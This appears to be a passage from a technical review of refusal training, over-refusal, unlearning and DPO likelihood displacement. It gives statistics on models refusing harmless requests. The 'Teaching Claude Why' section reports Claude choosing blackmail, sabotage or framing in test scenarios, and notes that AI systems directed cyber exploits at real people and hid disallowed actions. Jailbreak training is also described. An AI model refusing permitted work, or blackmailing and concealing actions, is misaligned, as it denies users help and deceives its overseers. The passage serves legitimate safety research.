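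*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem by applying 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that measures hazardous knowledge. One method was RMU, which pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random direction. In one example, the NPO and RMU models both picked a wrong letter, which counts as successful unlearning, but wrote nonsense when they had to produce an answer.

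NPO and RMU also scored similarly on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse than RMU at following written instructions and working through mathematical problems. Fan and colleagues conclude that NPO made the model forget too much, and that the multiple-choice tests did not detect this.

By contrast, refusal-based methods looked weak on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which don't offer refusal as an answer. On open questions their results varied widely, and DPO towards refusals did best among them. It also scored close to the original model on written instructions and mathematics. Yuan and colleagues measured a utility of 0.00 for DPO, but their DPO model also kept its mathematics score. The damage was in its answers to short factual questions, which the written tests of Fan and colleagues did not include.

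The poor multiple-choice scores of refusal-based methods may still be a real warning, because a model that replies "I don't know" to an open question may be able to pick the right answer when it has to choose. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) tests for this in models that handle both images and text. It instructs the model to reply with one letter from A to D, so that refusing can't lower the score, and compares the accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing. For hazardous knowledge, a developer needs to test with both open questions and forced choices, since suppressed knowledge can often be recovered. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, found that no family of methods in their survey matches retraining without the data.

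## Teaching refusal from harmful requests, and the harmless requests refused with them

When researchers taught models to answer "I don't know" about some people, the models started giving the same answer about other people. Similarly, when developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, the models also start refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The trainer first collects harmful requests and attaches a refusal to each, often one that another language model wrote. The trainer then mixes these pairs with ordinary requests and helpful answers, and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. Finally, the trainer tests the model on new harmful requests, which it should refuse, and on harmless requests that resemble them, which it should answer. Refusing the harmless ones is *over-refusal*. (Trainers can also teach refusal with preference pairs, which have problems of their own.)

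With harmful requests $x_h$, refusals $y_r$, ordinary requests $x_b$ and helpful answers $y_a$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum \ell(x_h, y_r) + (1-\alpha)\sum \ell(x_b, y_a)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual prediction loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight on safety. Harmful answers lose probability only because the refusal gains it, and since a refusal is an ordinary sentence, the model stays fluent. But the loss contains no information about where refusing should stop, beyond the ordinary requests that the trainer happened to include.

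### Measuring over-refusal

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, reproduced a standard recipe from 2023. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, plus 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. Afterwards, more than 90% of the models' replies to harmful requests were safe. However, the models also refused more than 20% of requests that only look toxic, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

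The rate depends heavily on the test. The table shows five over-refusal benchmarks and how often the two models refused their harmless prompts.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Source of the prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People wrote them and experts checked them | 34% | 21% |
| CoCoNot | 379 | GPT-4 expanded handwritten examples; people and models checked them | 13% | 6% |
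| OKTest | 300 | GPT-4 wrote them around toxic words; people reviewed them | 13% | 11% |
| PHTest | 3,269 | An automated tool generated them; GPT-4 checked them | 20% | 15% |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | Another model wrote them around toxic words; several models checked them | 66% | 41% |

The same Qwen model looks fairly permissive on OKTest but refuses so many OR-Bench prompts that it looks nearly unusable. No person checked the OR-Bench prompts, so some of the gap may come from prompts that are less clearly harmless. Lu and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for typical refusal words, so they counted evasive replies without those words as answers.

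### Why similar prompts get the same refusal

Lu and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on three questions as they fine-tuned it: how to "terminate" disliked people, how to eliminate jobs at a company, and what happens when a hurricane forms. For each question, they measured the *refusal probability*, the total probability the model gave to a fixed list of refusal phrases. In the early and middle parts of training, this probability reached about 10% even for the hurricane question.

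If the model sampled its replies, it would refuse the hurricane question about one time in ten. An ordinary test would miss this, because a model that always picks its most likely reply would still answer. Refusals made up less than 5% of the training examples, so a model that had learned only how common refusals are, whatever the request, would refuse about half as often. The average probability of refusal over 300 ordinary prompts also rose sharply.

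Lu and colleagues explain the spread with a kernel that describes how training on one prompt changes the model's output on others. They apply it to the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses. In an invented example, suppose the model has a 2% chance of refusing each of three prompts, and training raises the logit of the refusal's first token by 5 on the harmful one. If the other logits stay the same, its chance of refusing that prompt rises to 75%. The chance rises to 53% on a harmless prompt that receives 80% of the logit change, and to 8% on an ordinary prompt that receives 30%. The ordinary examples in the training mixture counteract the spread to ordinary prompts by training the model to start with a normal answer, but the mixture contains little that does this for harmless prompts that sound harmful.

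To check this, the researchers estimated the size of the kernel between groups of 25 prompts. It was large between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts throughout training, and fine-tuning hardly changed it. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the size of the kernel doesn't show whether an update on one prompt makes refusal more or less likely on another.

They then tried to reduce the similarity by adding a stage before ordinary refusal training, which they call *contrastive refinement*. It uses 500 toxic prompts and the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. A loss at a middle layer pushes the internal representations of the two groups apart, with the strongest push on the most similar pairs. The layers above stay frozen.

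On Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 66% to 29% on OR-Bench and to between 4% and 9% on the other three benchmarks outside the training data. The share of safe replies to harmful requests barely changed, from 95% to 94%. A simpler remedy, adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data, reduced OR-Bench refusals only to 47%, and that model still refused 26% of the XSTest prompts it was trained on.

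Contrastive refinement also lowered the quality of the answers somewhat. A judge model preferred its answers to the ordinary refusal-trained model's in 45.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The kernel between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts shrank as intended, but the researchers measured this on XSTest prompts, and the contrastive stage had already trained the model on the harmless ones.

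### Harmless phrases that become cues for refusal

The kernel account can show that two prompts are similar to the model, but it doesn't identify what they share. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for the shared parts in the prompts' wording. One harmful request in their study is for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Fine-tuning teaches the model to associate refusal with the whole request, including "Can you help me" and the idea of creating a video. The researchers call these harmless cues *refusal triggers*.

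They ask GPT-4o to list the harmless events in a harmful request and write a new request that keeps those events but drops the harmful intent. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents becomes one about opening it and retrieving documents legally. They then send the new request to GPT-4o, and if it refuses, they repeat the process with a different random seed.

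The researchers also rewrote each trigger request at three levels, each further from the original. Level 1 changes only the wording, level 2 may drop one detail, and level 3 may drop several. They tested all of these on a version of Llama-3-8B whose refusals had mostly been removed already. The table shows how often this model refused the harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) | With ordinary examples ($\alpha = 0.2$) |
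|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Level 1 | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Level 2 | 3% | 100% | 64% |
| Level 3 | 2% | 96% | 45% |

A model trained only on refusals refused almost every request in this test, however far the request was from the harmful original. When the training data also included ordinary examples, the model refused less often as requests moved further from the original. In the internal representations of a second model, Llama 2, the ordinary requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

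### Matched and generic harmless examples

If harmless phrases have become cues for refusal, training on examples that pair those phrases with helpful answers should make the model stop treating them as cues. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 generic Alpaca examples with 248 trigger requests, each paired with a helpful answer. The next table gives results for the same version of Llama-3-8B.

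| Test | Before training | Generic examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala), refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K), refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench, refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset, refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench), not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

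The matched examples reduced over-refusal on every test, even though there were about ninety times fewer of them. With them, the model also complied with more harmful requests. In these results, refusal stayed above its starting level on every test of harmless requests, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings it below that level. The model still refused more than half of the prompts in the two hardest tests.

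The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of matched examples because the generic recipe did so badly. Its model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, even after training on thousands of ordinary questions. Lu and colleagues took ordinary examples from the same source but started from a different version of the model and balanced the data differently. Their Llama-3-8B refused only 41% of OR-Bench prompts.

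The harmless examples have to match the harmful ones very closely. When the researchers built the harmless examples from level 2 rewrites, the model refused 55% of everyday requests, almost as many as with generic data. With level 3 rewrites, it refused 60%. Dropping a single detail apparently removed most of the benefit. When the two requests in a pair differ in little except harmful intent, the model has few other features it can use to tell them apart.

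Reinforcement learning gave different results on the same model. The reward depended on whether a reply was harmful, and a KL penalty kept the model close to the reference model. With generic examples, the model refused no mathematics problems and only 7% of everyday requests, but it still refused 98% of the OR-Bench prompts. Matched examples reduced that to 57%, but the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 8% to 25%. So training a model to refuse harmful requests need not make it refuse school mathematics, although the experiment doesn't show whether the KL penalty or training on the model's own replies prevented those refusals.

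### Harmless requests framed like attacks

Many harmful requests are *jailbreaks*, prompts that use role play, a hypothetical story or similar framing to get past a model's safety training. People also use these framings for harmless purposes, such as writing fiction. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested whether a model could learn to refuse jailbreaks without also refusing harmless requests that are framed the same way.

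They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 harmful jailbreaks and used a vote of three classifiers to label each answer harmful or safe. They kept the prompts that produced both kinds of answer, ranked them by how often the model's answers were harmful, and trained on the hardest half, using one of the model's own safe answers as the target for each prompt. In a second version, they alternated these examples with harmless requests in jailbreak form, paired with the model's own helpful answers.

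| Model and training data | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-like requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
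| Hardest jailbreaks | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

After about 120 training steps on jailbreaks alone, the larger model refused a third of plain harmless requests. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary requests instead hardly changed its refusal rate on harmless requests, so the jailbreak examples caused the increase. The training targets were the model's own answers, so avoiding text from other sources does not by itself keep refusal from spreading.

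With the lookalikes added, both models refused fewer harmless requests, but still far more than they had originally. Training on randomly chosen jailbreaks led to fewer refusals of the lookalikes than training on the hardest jailbreaks, but it also let more attacks succeed. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a wider range of attacks may teach models finer distinctions.

They argue that the jailbreak framing of the harmless examples teaches the model to tell the two kinds apart. Their experiment can't establish this, because no run combined the jailbreaks with ordinary harmless requests. Helpful answers to harmless requests of any kind might have reduced refusals somewhat. Xue and colleagues provide better support for using close matches, since they compared matched examples with generic ones.

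### Removing refusal on one topic

Training a model to stop refusing requests on one topic also affects its refusals on others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers used unlearning to remove refusals on a single topic, either cybersecurity or safety, from Mistral and Qwen models with about seven billion parameters. They then measured refusals in seven areas, including bias, privacy, toxicity, and medical and legal questions.

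The models complied more on the chosen topic, but they could also become less likely to refuse in unrelated areas. This is a form of *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training causes misbehaviour in areas it did not cover. Unlearning refusal on safety affected other areas, such as bias, more than unlearning it on cybersecurity did. The effect spread more readily between topics with similar internal representations in the earlier layers, as a similarity account would predict.

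Adding an ordinary supervised loss on a small amount of data from the affected areas restored most of the lost refusals while keeping refusal low on the chosen topic. A trainer can do this only after finding out which areas have changed. The experiments were also about removing refusals, so they don't show whether teaching a model to refuse on one topic changes behaviour other than refusal.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

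All the remedies so far are meant to separate requests to answer from requests to refuse more accurately. Some requests can't be separated this way, because the same question can come from a student or an attacker. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) twice asked OpenAI's o3, a model that had learned to refuse, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when it began more bluntly.

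Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge the reply instead of the request. In the supervised stage, a model receives the request together with the relevant safety policy and chooses whether to answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest something safe. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.

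Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is the reply's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the user's goal. Suppose detailed instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with a useful alternative scores 0.6 and 1 (invented numbers). The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward, as GRPO does, the bare refusal ends up below average and becomes less likely.

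Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with safe completions gave safer replies when the user's intent was unclear. It was about as safe as the refusal-trained model on clearly harmless and malicious prompts overall, but slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous prompts, and by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition, so part of that larger gain comes from the scoring.

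Human ratings don't depend on that scale. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The proportion of replies they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. These results support training toward a richer target than a fixed refusal, but they don't include over-refusal rates comparable to those on OR-Bench or XSTest.

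### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

An AI agent can also cause harm when nobody has asked it to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude in fictional scenarios where it could achieve a goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases on average.

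They first trained it on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant did not take the harmful option, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers to such scenarios with an added instruction to consider ethics, and removed the instruction before training. In the new answers, the assistant still did not take the harmful option, but it now tended to explain why.

In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight and asks Claude for advice, and Claude gives a considered answer. Claude drafted these answers, then rewrote them to follow its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

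| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, harmful option declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The advice data matched the result of the largest test-like dataset with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and training on it carried over better to other situations. On a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, the model trained on advice did best, while training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but still misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus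 4.5.

All of these datasets consist of good answers to imitate, so the comparison is between kinds of positive example. It shows that copying the right action can teach a model very little beyond that action. Without the final rewrite, the advice data worked hardly better than no added data, which suggests that the unfamiliar setting was not enough either. The content of the answers made most of the difference on the blackmail and sabotage tests. The cause is less clear for the broader audit, because the advice data also covered many parts of the constitution, and that variety may have helped.

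Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical alignment fine-tuning if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. An example of good conduct fits many rules, just as a refused request contains many possible cues for refusal. Earlier training affects which rule the model learns.

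Such methods have not eliminated misbehaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, argues that researchers increasingly need to examine models' internal workings to predict how training will affect their alignment.

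Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report success with narrower goals. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each agent worked on one failure at a time, and a fix for deception that still works in new tests of deception is easier to achieve and check than a general change in how a model behaves.

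## Preference pairs that made a model refuse less

A trainer can also teach refusal by pairing a refusal with a worse reply and using DPO to favour the refusal. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Unintentional Unalignment* on two models that already refused most harmful requests, and both began to refuse fewer of them. This happened even though the loss contains a good answer as well as a bad one, which makes the method look safer than a bare penalty.

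The preference pairs were built from about 370 training prompts in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The model to be trained generated two replies to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one reply was a refusal, it became the preferred reply. If both had the same label, a second model that scores general quality chose between them. Training lasted one epoch, or about a dozen updates.

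On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model from Google, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on prompts outside the training set. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drops, because nothing in the training was meant to keep the models helpful.

The models already refused so often that both sampled replies were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After training on such pairs, Llama complied with a prompt that asked for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. In the pair for that prompt, the preferred reply began "I cannot write an email", the rejected one began "I can't help you", and both ended with the same offer of other help.

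In most pairs, DPO was therefore penalizing a good refusal. Razin and colleagues also trained separate models on only the pairs with two refusals and only the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell in both cases. The drop from training on non-refusals is less surprising, because the preferred reply in those pairs is itself harmful. They used the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable, so a lower rate might have reduced refusals less.

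### One prompt and one-token answers

Earlier researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on long answers, large numbers of training examples, limited model capacity or the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with single-token answers. The prompt quotes a statement and asks whether the model would say it. They ran 100 steps of DPO and repeated the experiment with up to ten different prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

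| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes | – |
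| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

Some of these losses are trivial because a vocabulary contains several tokens for the same word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Llama's "Yes", for example, lost nearly all its probability to other spellings of "yes". The losses are worrying when the two answers mean nearly the same thing. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

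This reversal didn't last. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 forms of "no" had gained the most. In the Gemma runs, "No" finished 0.84 above its starting probability. The demonstration therefore shows that a model can become more likely to give the opposite answer before it learns the preferred one, which matters if training stops at that point. The refusal experiment used far fewer updates but a learning rate 50 times higher, so it's hard to say whether its refusals would have recovered with more training.

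### Why the preferred answer can lose probability

The DPO loss rewards only the gap between the two answers, so it allows displacement but doesn't explain why it happens. The earlier calculation showed that when each answer is one token, the upward and downward pushes on every other token's logit cancel. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, the preferred token can never lose probability if the prompt's feature vector stays fixed. The squeezing effect alone therefore can't explain the results in the table.

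Their explanation is that training also moves the feature vector. Call this vector $h$. Each token $z$ has an *output vector* $W_z$, and its logit is the dot product of $W_z$ and $h$. If $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, one step of size $\eta$ makes the changes

$$\Delta h = \eta\,(W_w - W_l), \qquad \Delta W_w = \eta\, h, \qquad \Delta W_l = -\eta\, h$$

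The changes to the output vectors always favour the preferred token. The change to $h$ affects every token in the vocabulary, and to first order it moves the logit of token $z$ by

$$\eta\,\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. When the two output vectors are alike, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remainder may point towards a token with a quite different meaning.

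This invented example uses three tokens and vectors of two numbers. The first number roughly measures how negative a word is, and "Never" is more negative than "No". The feature vector starts at (0.2, 1), and the step size is 0.1.

| Token | Output vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (4, 0) | 71% | 51% |
| Never (rejected) | (6, −2) | 14% | 4% |
| Yes | (−4, 0) | 14% | 45% |

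Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−2, 2), which points away from negative words. The step moves the feature vector to (0, 1.2), and "Yes" gains the most. The loss still falls, because "No" is now about 14 times as likely as "Never", up from 5 times.

Razin and colleagues checked the geometry in real models by splitting the difference between the two output vectors into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part at right angles to it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part along the vector for "No" had length 0.16 and the part at right angles had length 3.14, so the update was almost at right angles to the vector for "No". The part at right angles was longer for every model and pair they list. The relative lengths don't predict how bad displacement will be, though, since the probability of "No" fell much further in OLMo-1B, where the two parts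 were closer in length.

Longer answers add another source of displacement, because the model computes a new feature vector at each position and the two answers' vectors may be similar. Ren's explanation, that the pushes stop cancelling once the two texts diverge, may also apply to longer answers. It can't apply to one-token answers, because they have no later positions where the texts could diverge.

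### A score for pairs that are too similar

From this analysis Razin and colleagues derived the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. To compute it, add up the feature vectors at all positions of the preferred answer to get $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $H_l$. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h(x,\, y_{w,<k})$$

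where $h(x, y_{w,<k})$ is the feature vector the model computes from the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the preferred answer. The first term estimates how much the penalty on the rejected answer drags the preferred one down. The second estimates how much the preferred answer's own push lifts it. A high score predicts that the drag will win.

In the full theory, each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. The score approximates this by setting every coefficient to 1. In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined, a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

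To test it, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the preferred answers fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the answers' final feature vectors predicted displacement.

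One high-scoring pair consists of two tutorials on the same messy braid. In a low-scoring pair, the preferred answer is a crab bisque recipe of about 500 tokens, and the rejected one is a 16-token reply with no recipe. These examples suggest a weakness in the score, which tends to rise with the length of the rejected answer. Nearly all the dot products between feature vectors are positive, so a longer answer adds more positive terms. The test did not include length as a rival measure, so it's unclear how much of the score's success comes from length. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that replaces the sums with averages.

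### Filtering the pairs or adding a supervised term

They returned to the refusal experiment with this averaged score and kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs. In most of the pairs they removed, both replies refused or both complied, as one would hope.

They compared this with two other remedies. The first adds an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to DPO, which contributes an upward push on that answer's probability throughout training. The second replaces the sampled pairs with pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, written by various models and labelled by people. The middle columns of the table show the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability.

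| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all sampled pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| With supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the supervised term |

The supervised term made the preferred refusals more likely, as intended. But filtering increased refusals more, even though the preferred refusals became much less likely. The model evidently shifted to other refusals. The log-probability of the preferred answer, which much of this literature tries to protect, is therefore a poor guide to whether the model refuses.

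A preference loss trains the model to raise the probability of one reply relative to another, but it doesn't determine which other replies gain probability. If both replies refuse, the difference between them carries almost no information about refusing, so the update can move the model in a direction that has little to do with safety. If only one refuses, much of what the model learns is the difference between refusing and complying.

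The filtered set had only about 18 pairs, but less training could explain only a smaller drop in refusals, not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when more were kept, refusals fell again. A trainer using this remedy therefore has to discard most of the data or find a way to generate pairs that differ more.

The human-labelled pairs complicate the earlier argument that off-policy penalties do more harm. These replies came from other models, yet the preferred ones gained probability, while the model's own samples produced severe displacement. Two samples from a model that usually refuses are likely to be two similar refusals. Sampling from the current model avoids penalties on very unlikely text, but it can also produce pairs with nothing useful to teach. (The run on human-labelled pairs used a learning rate five times lower, which makes the size of the changes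 hard to compare, though not their direction.)

### Changing the balance between the two pushes

Two proposals from 2026 keep all the data and instead change how strongly training raises or lowers the probabilities of answers. Mouiche and Bahi's gate weakens the penalty on rejected answers that have become unlikely. They also combined it with other preference losses, including IPO, which aims for a fixed difference between the two log-ratios, and Cal-DPO, which also pulls the log-ratios towards fixed targets. The next table compares changes in log-probability under these two losses, without the gate, with the earlier Pythia-410M results for DPO. "Gap" is the increase in separation between preferred and rejected answers.

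| Loss | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| DPO with gate | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |

The gate does best on unrelated answers, but Cal-DPO does nearly as well without a gate. In the version that uses a rejected answer's least likely tokens, adding the gate to IPO turned a small loss on preferred answers into a gain of 1.0 to 1.2.

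Good results on general preference data may not carry over to refusals. IPO nearly stopped displacement on the general data, but when Razin and colleagues used it on their refusal pairs, the log-probability of the preferred refusals fell by 73 in Gemma and 66 in Llama. The gate might have a similar problem. It stays open while the rejected answer is fairly likely, and a refusal that the model has just sampled often will be. The gate would then start to act only after DPO had already made that refusal much less likely.

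Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, address similarity more directly. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. Any loss that depends only on these two log-probabilities pushes along the same two directions, with some strength $d_w$ upward on the preferred answer and $d_l$ downward on the rejected one. For very small steps, the preferred answer's log-probability changes at the rate

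$$d_w \lVert s_w\rVert^2 - d_l\,\langle s_w, s_l\rangle$$

DPO sets $d_w = d_l$, so the preferred answer's probability falls whenever $\langle s_w, s_l\rangle$ is larger than $\lVert s_w\rVert^2$. The CHES score is based on the same comparison, but uses summed feature vectors instead of gradients.

A different balance can avoid the fall. If the two gradients have a positive dot product, the preferred answer holds steady or rises while the rejected one holds steady or falls as long as

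$$\frac{\langle s_w, s_l\rangle}{\lVert s_w\rVert^2} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert s_l\rVert^2}{\langle s_w, s_l\rangle}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the *disentanglement band*. If the gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5 and a dot product of 1.2, the band runs from 1.2 to about 1.9. DPO's ratio of 1 lies below it, so with both strengths at 1 the preferred answer falls at a rate of 0.2 and the rejected one at 1.05. Their method, *reward calibration*, rescales the two strengths so that their ratio equals $\lVert s_l\rVert / \lVert s_w\rVert$, here 1.5. The preferred answer then rises at 0.24 and the rejected one falls at 0.37, though the gap between them grows more slowly than before.

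The band narrows as the two gradients become more alike, and it shrinks to a single point when they have the same direction. Two nearly identical refusals therefore leave almost no weighting that makes one more likely and the other less likely. Reweighting is least useful on the pairs that caused the harm in the refusal experiment, and discarding them seems better. The band also covers only the two answers in the pair, so a harmful third answer can become more likely while the model stays inside the band.

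Calibration usually had little effect on knowledge and reasoning scores. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised DPO's average score from 44.8 to 45.3. On Mistral-7B, it raised the average from 24.3 to 36.4, but models trained with several other losses scored about 36 without calibration. The uncalibrated DPO model did about as well as guessing on two multiple-choice tests, yet it solved 37.6% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 38.2% for the calibrated model. A collapsed model would be unlikely to solve that many, so the twelve-point gain may partly reflect a problem with the evaluation.

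### When displacement is harmless

Likelihood displacement does no harm if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is the simplest example, and the filtered refusal run is a more useful one. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction-following, where a request has many good answers. This would fit the many chat models that DPO has improved. Ren and Sutherland's models, for example, wrote better answers while the preferred answers in the data became less likely.

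Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct and nearly any probability that leaves a correct solution goes to a wrong one. Other researchers have found that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests, and Razin and colleagues count this as harmful displacement. Refusals fall somewhere in between, because there are many ways to decline a request, but a model that stops declining will often comply.

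The theory gives a formula for how any reply's probability will change. The formula's coefficients can be positive or negative, and Razin and colleagues could not say in general which kinds of reply will become more likely. In the refusal experiment, they could tell harmful displacement from harmless displacement because a judge model can easily sort replies into refusals and non-refusals. For most other behaviour, a trainer has to sample replies during training and read them.

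## Rejection sampling: learning only from accepted answers

In the refusal experiment, DPO did harm by penalizing replies that were good refusals. Rejection sampling avoids this problem because it trains only on answers that pass a check and doesn't penalize the rest.

The best-known version is RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, the trainer repeats these steps:

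1. Sample several answers to each prompt in a batch from the current model.
2. Score every answer, for example by comparing its final number with the known solution.
3. Discard all but the highest-scoring answers to each prompt, which normally means keeping the correct ones.
4. Fine-tune the model on what remains, using the ordinary supervised loss.

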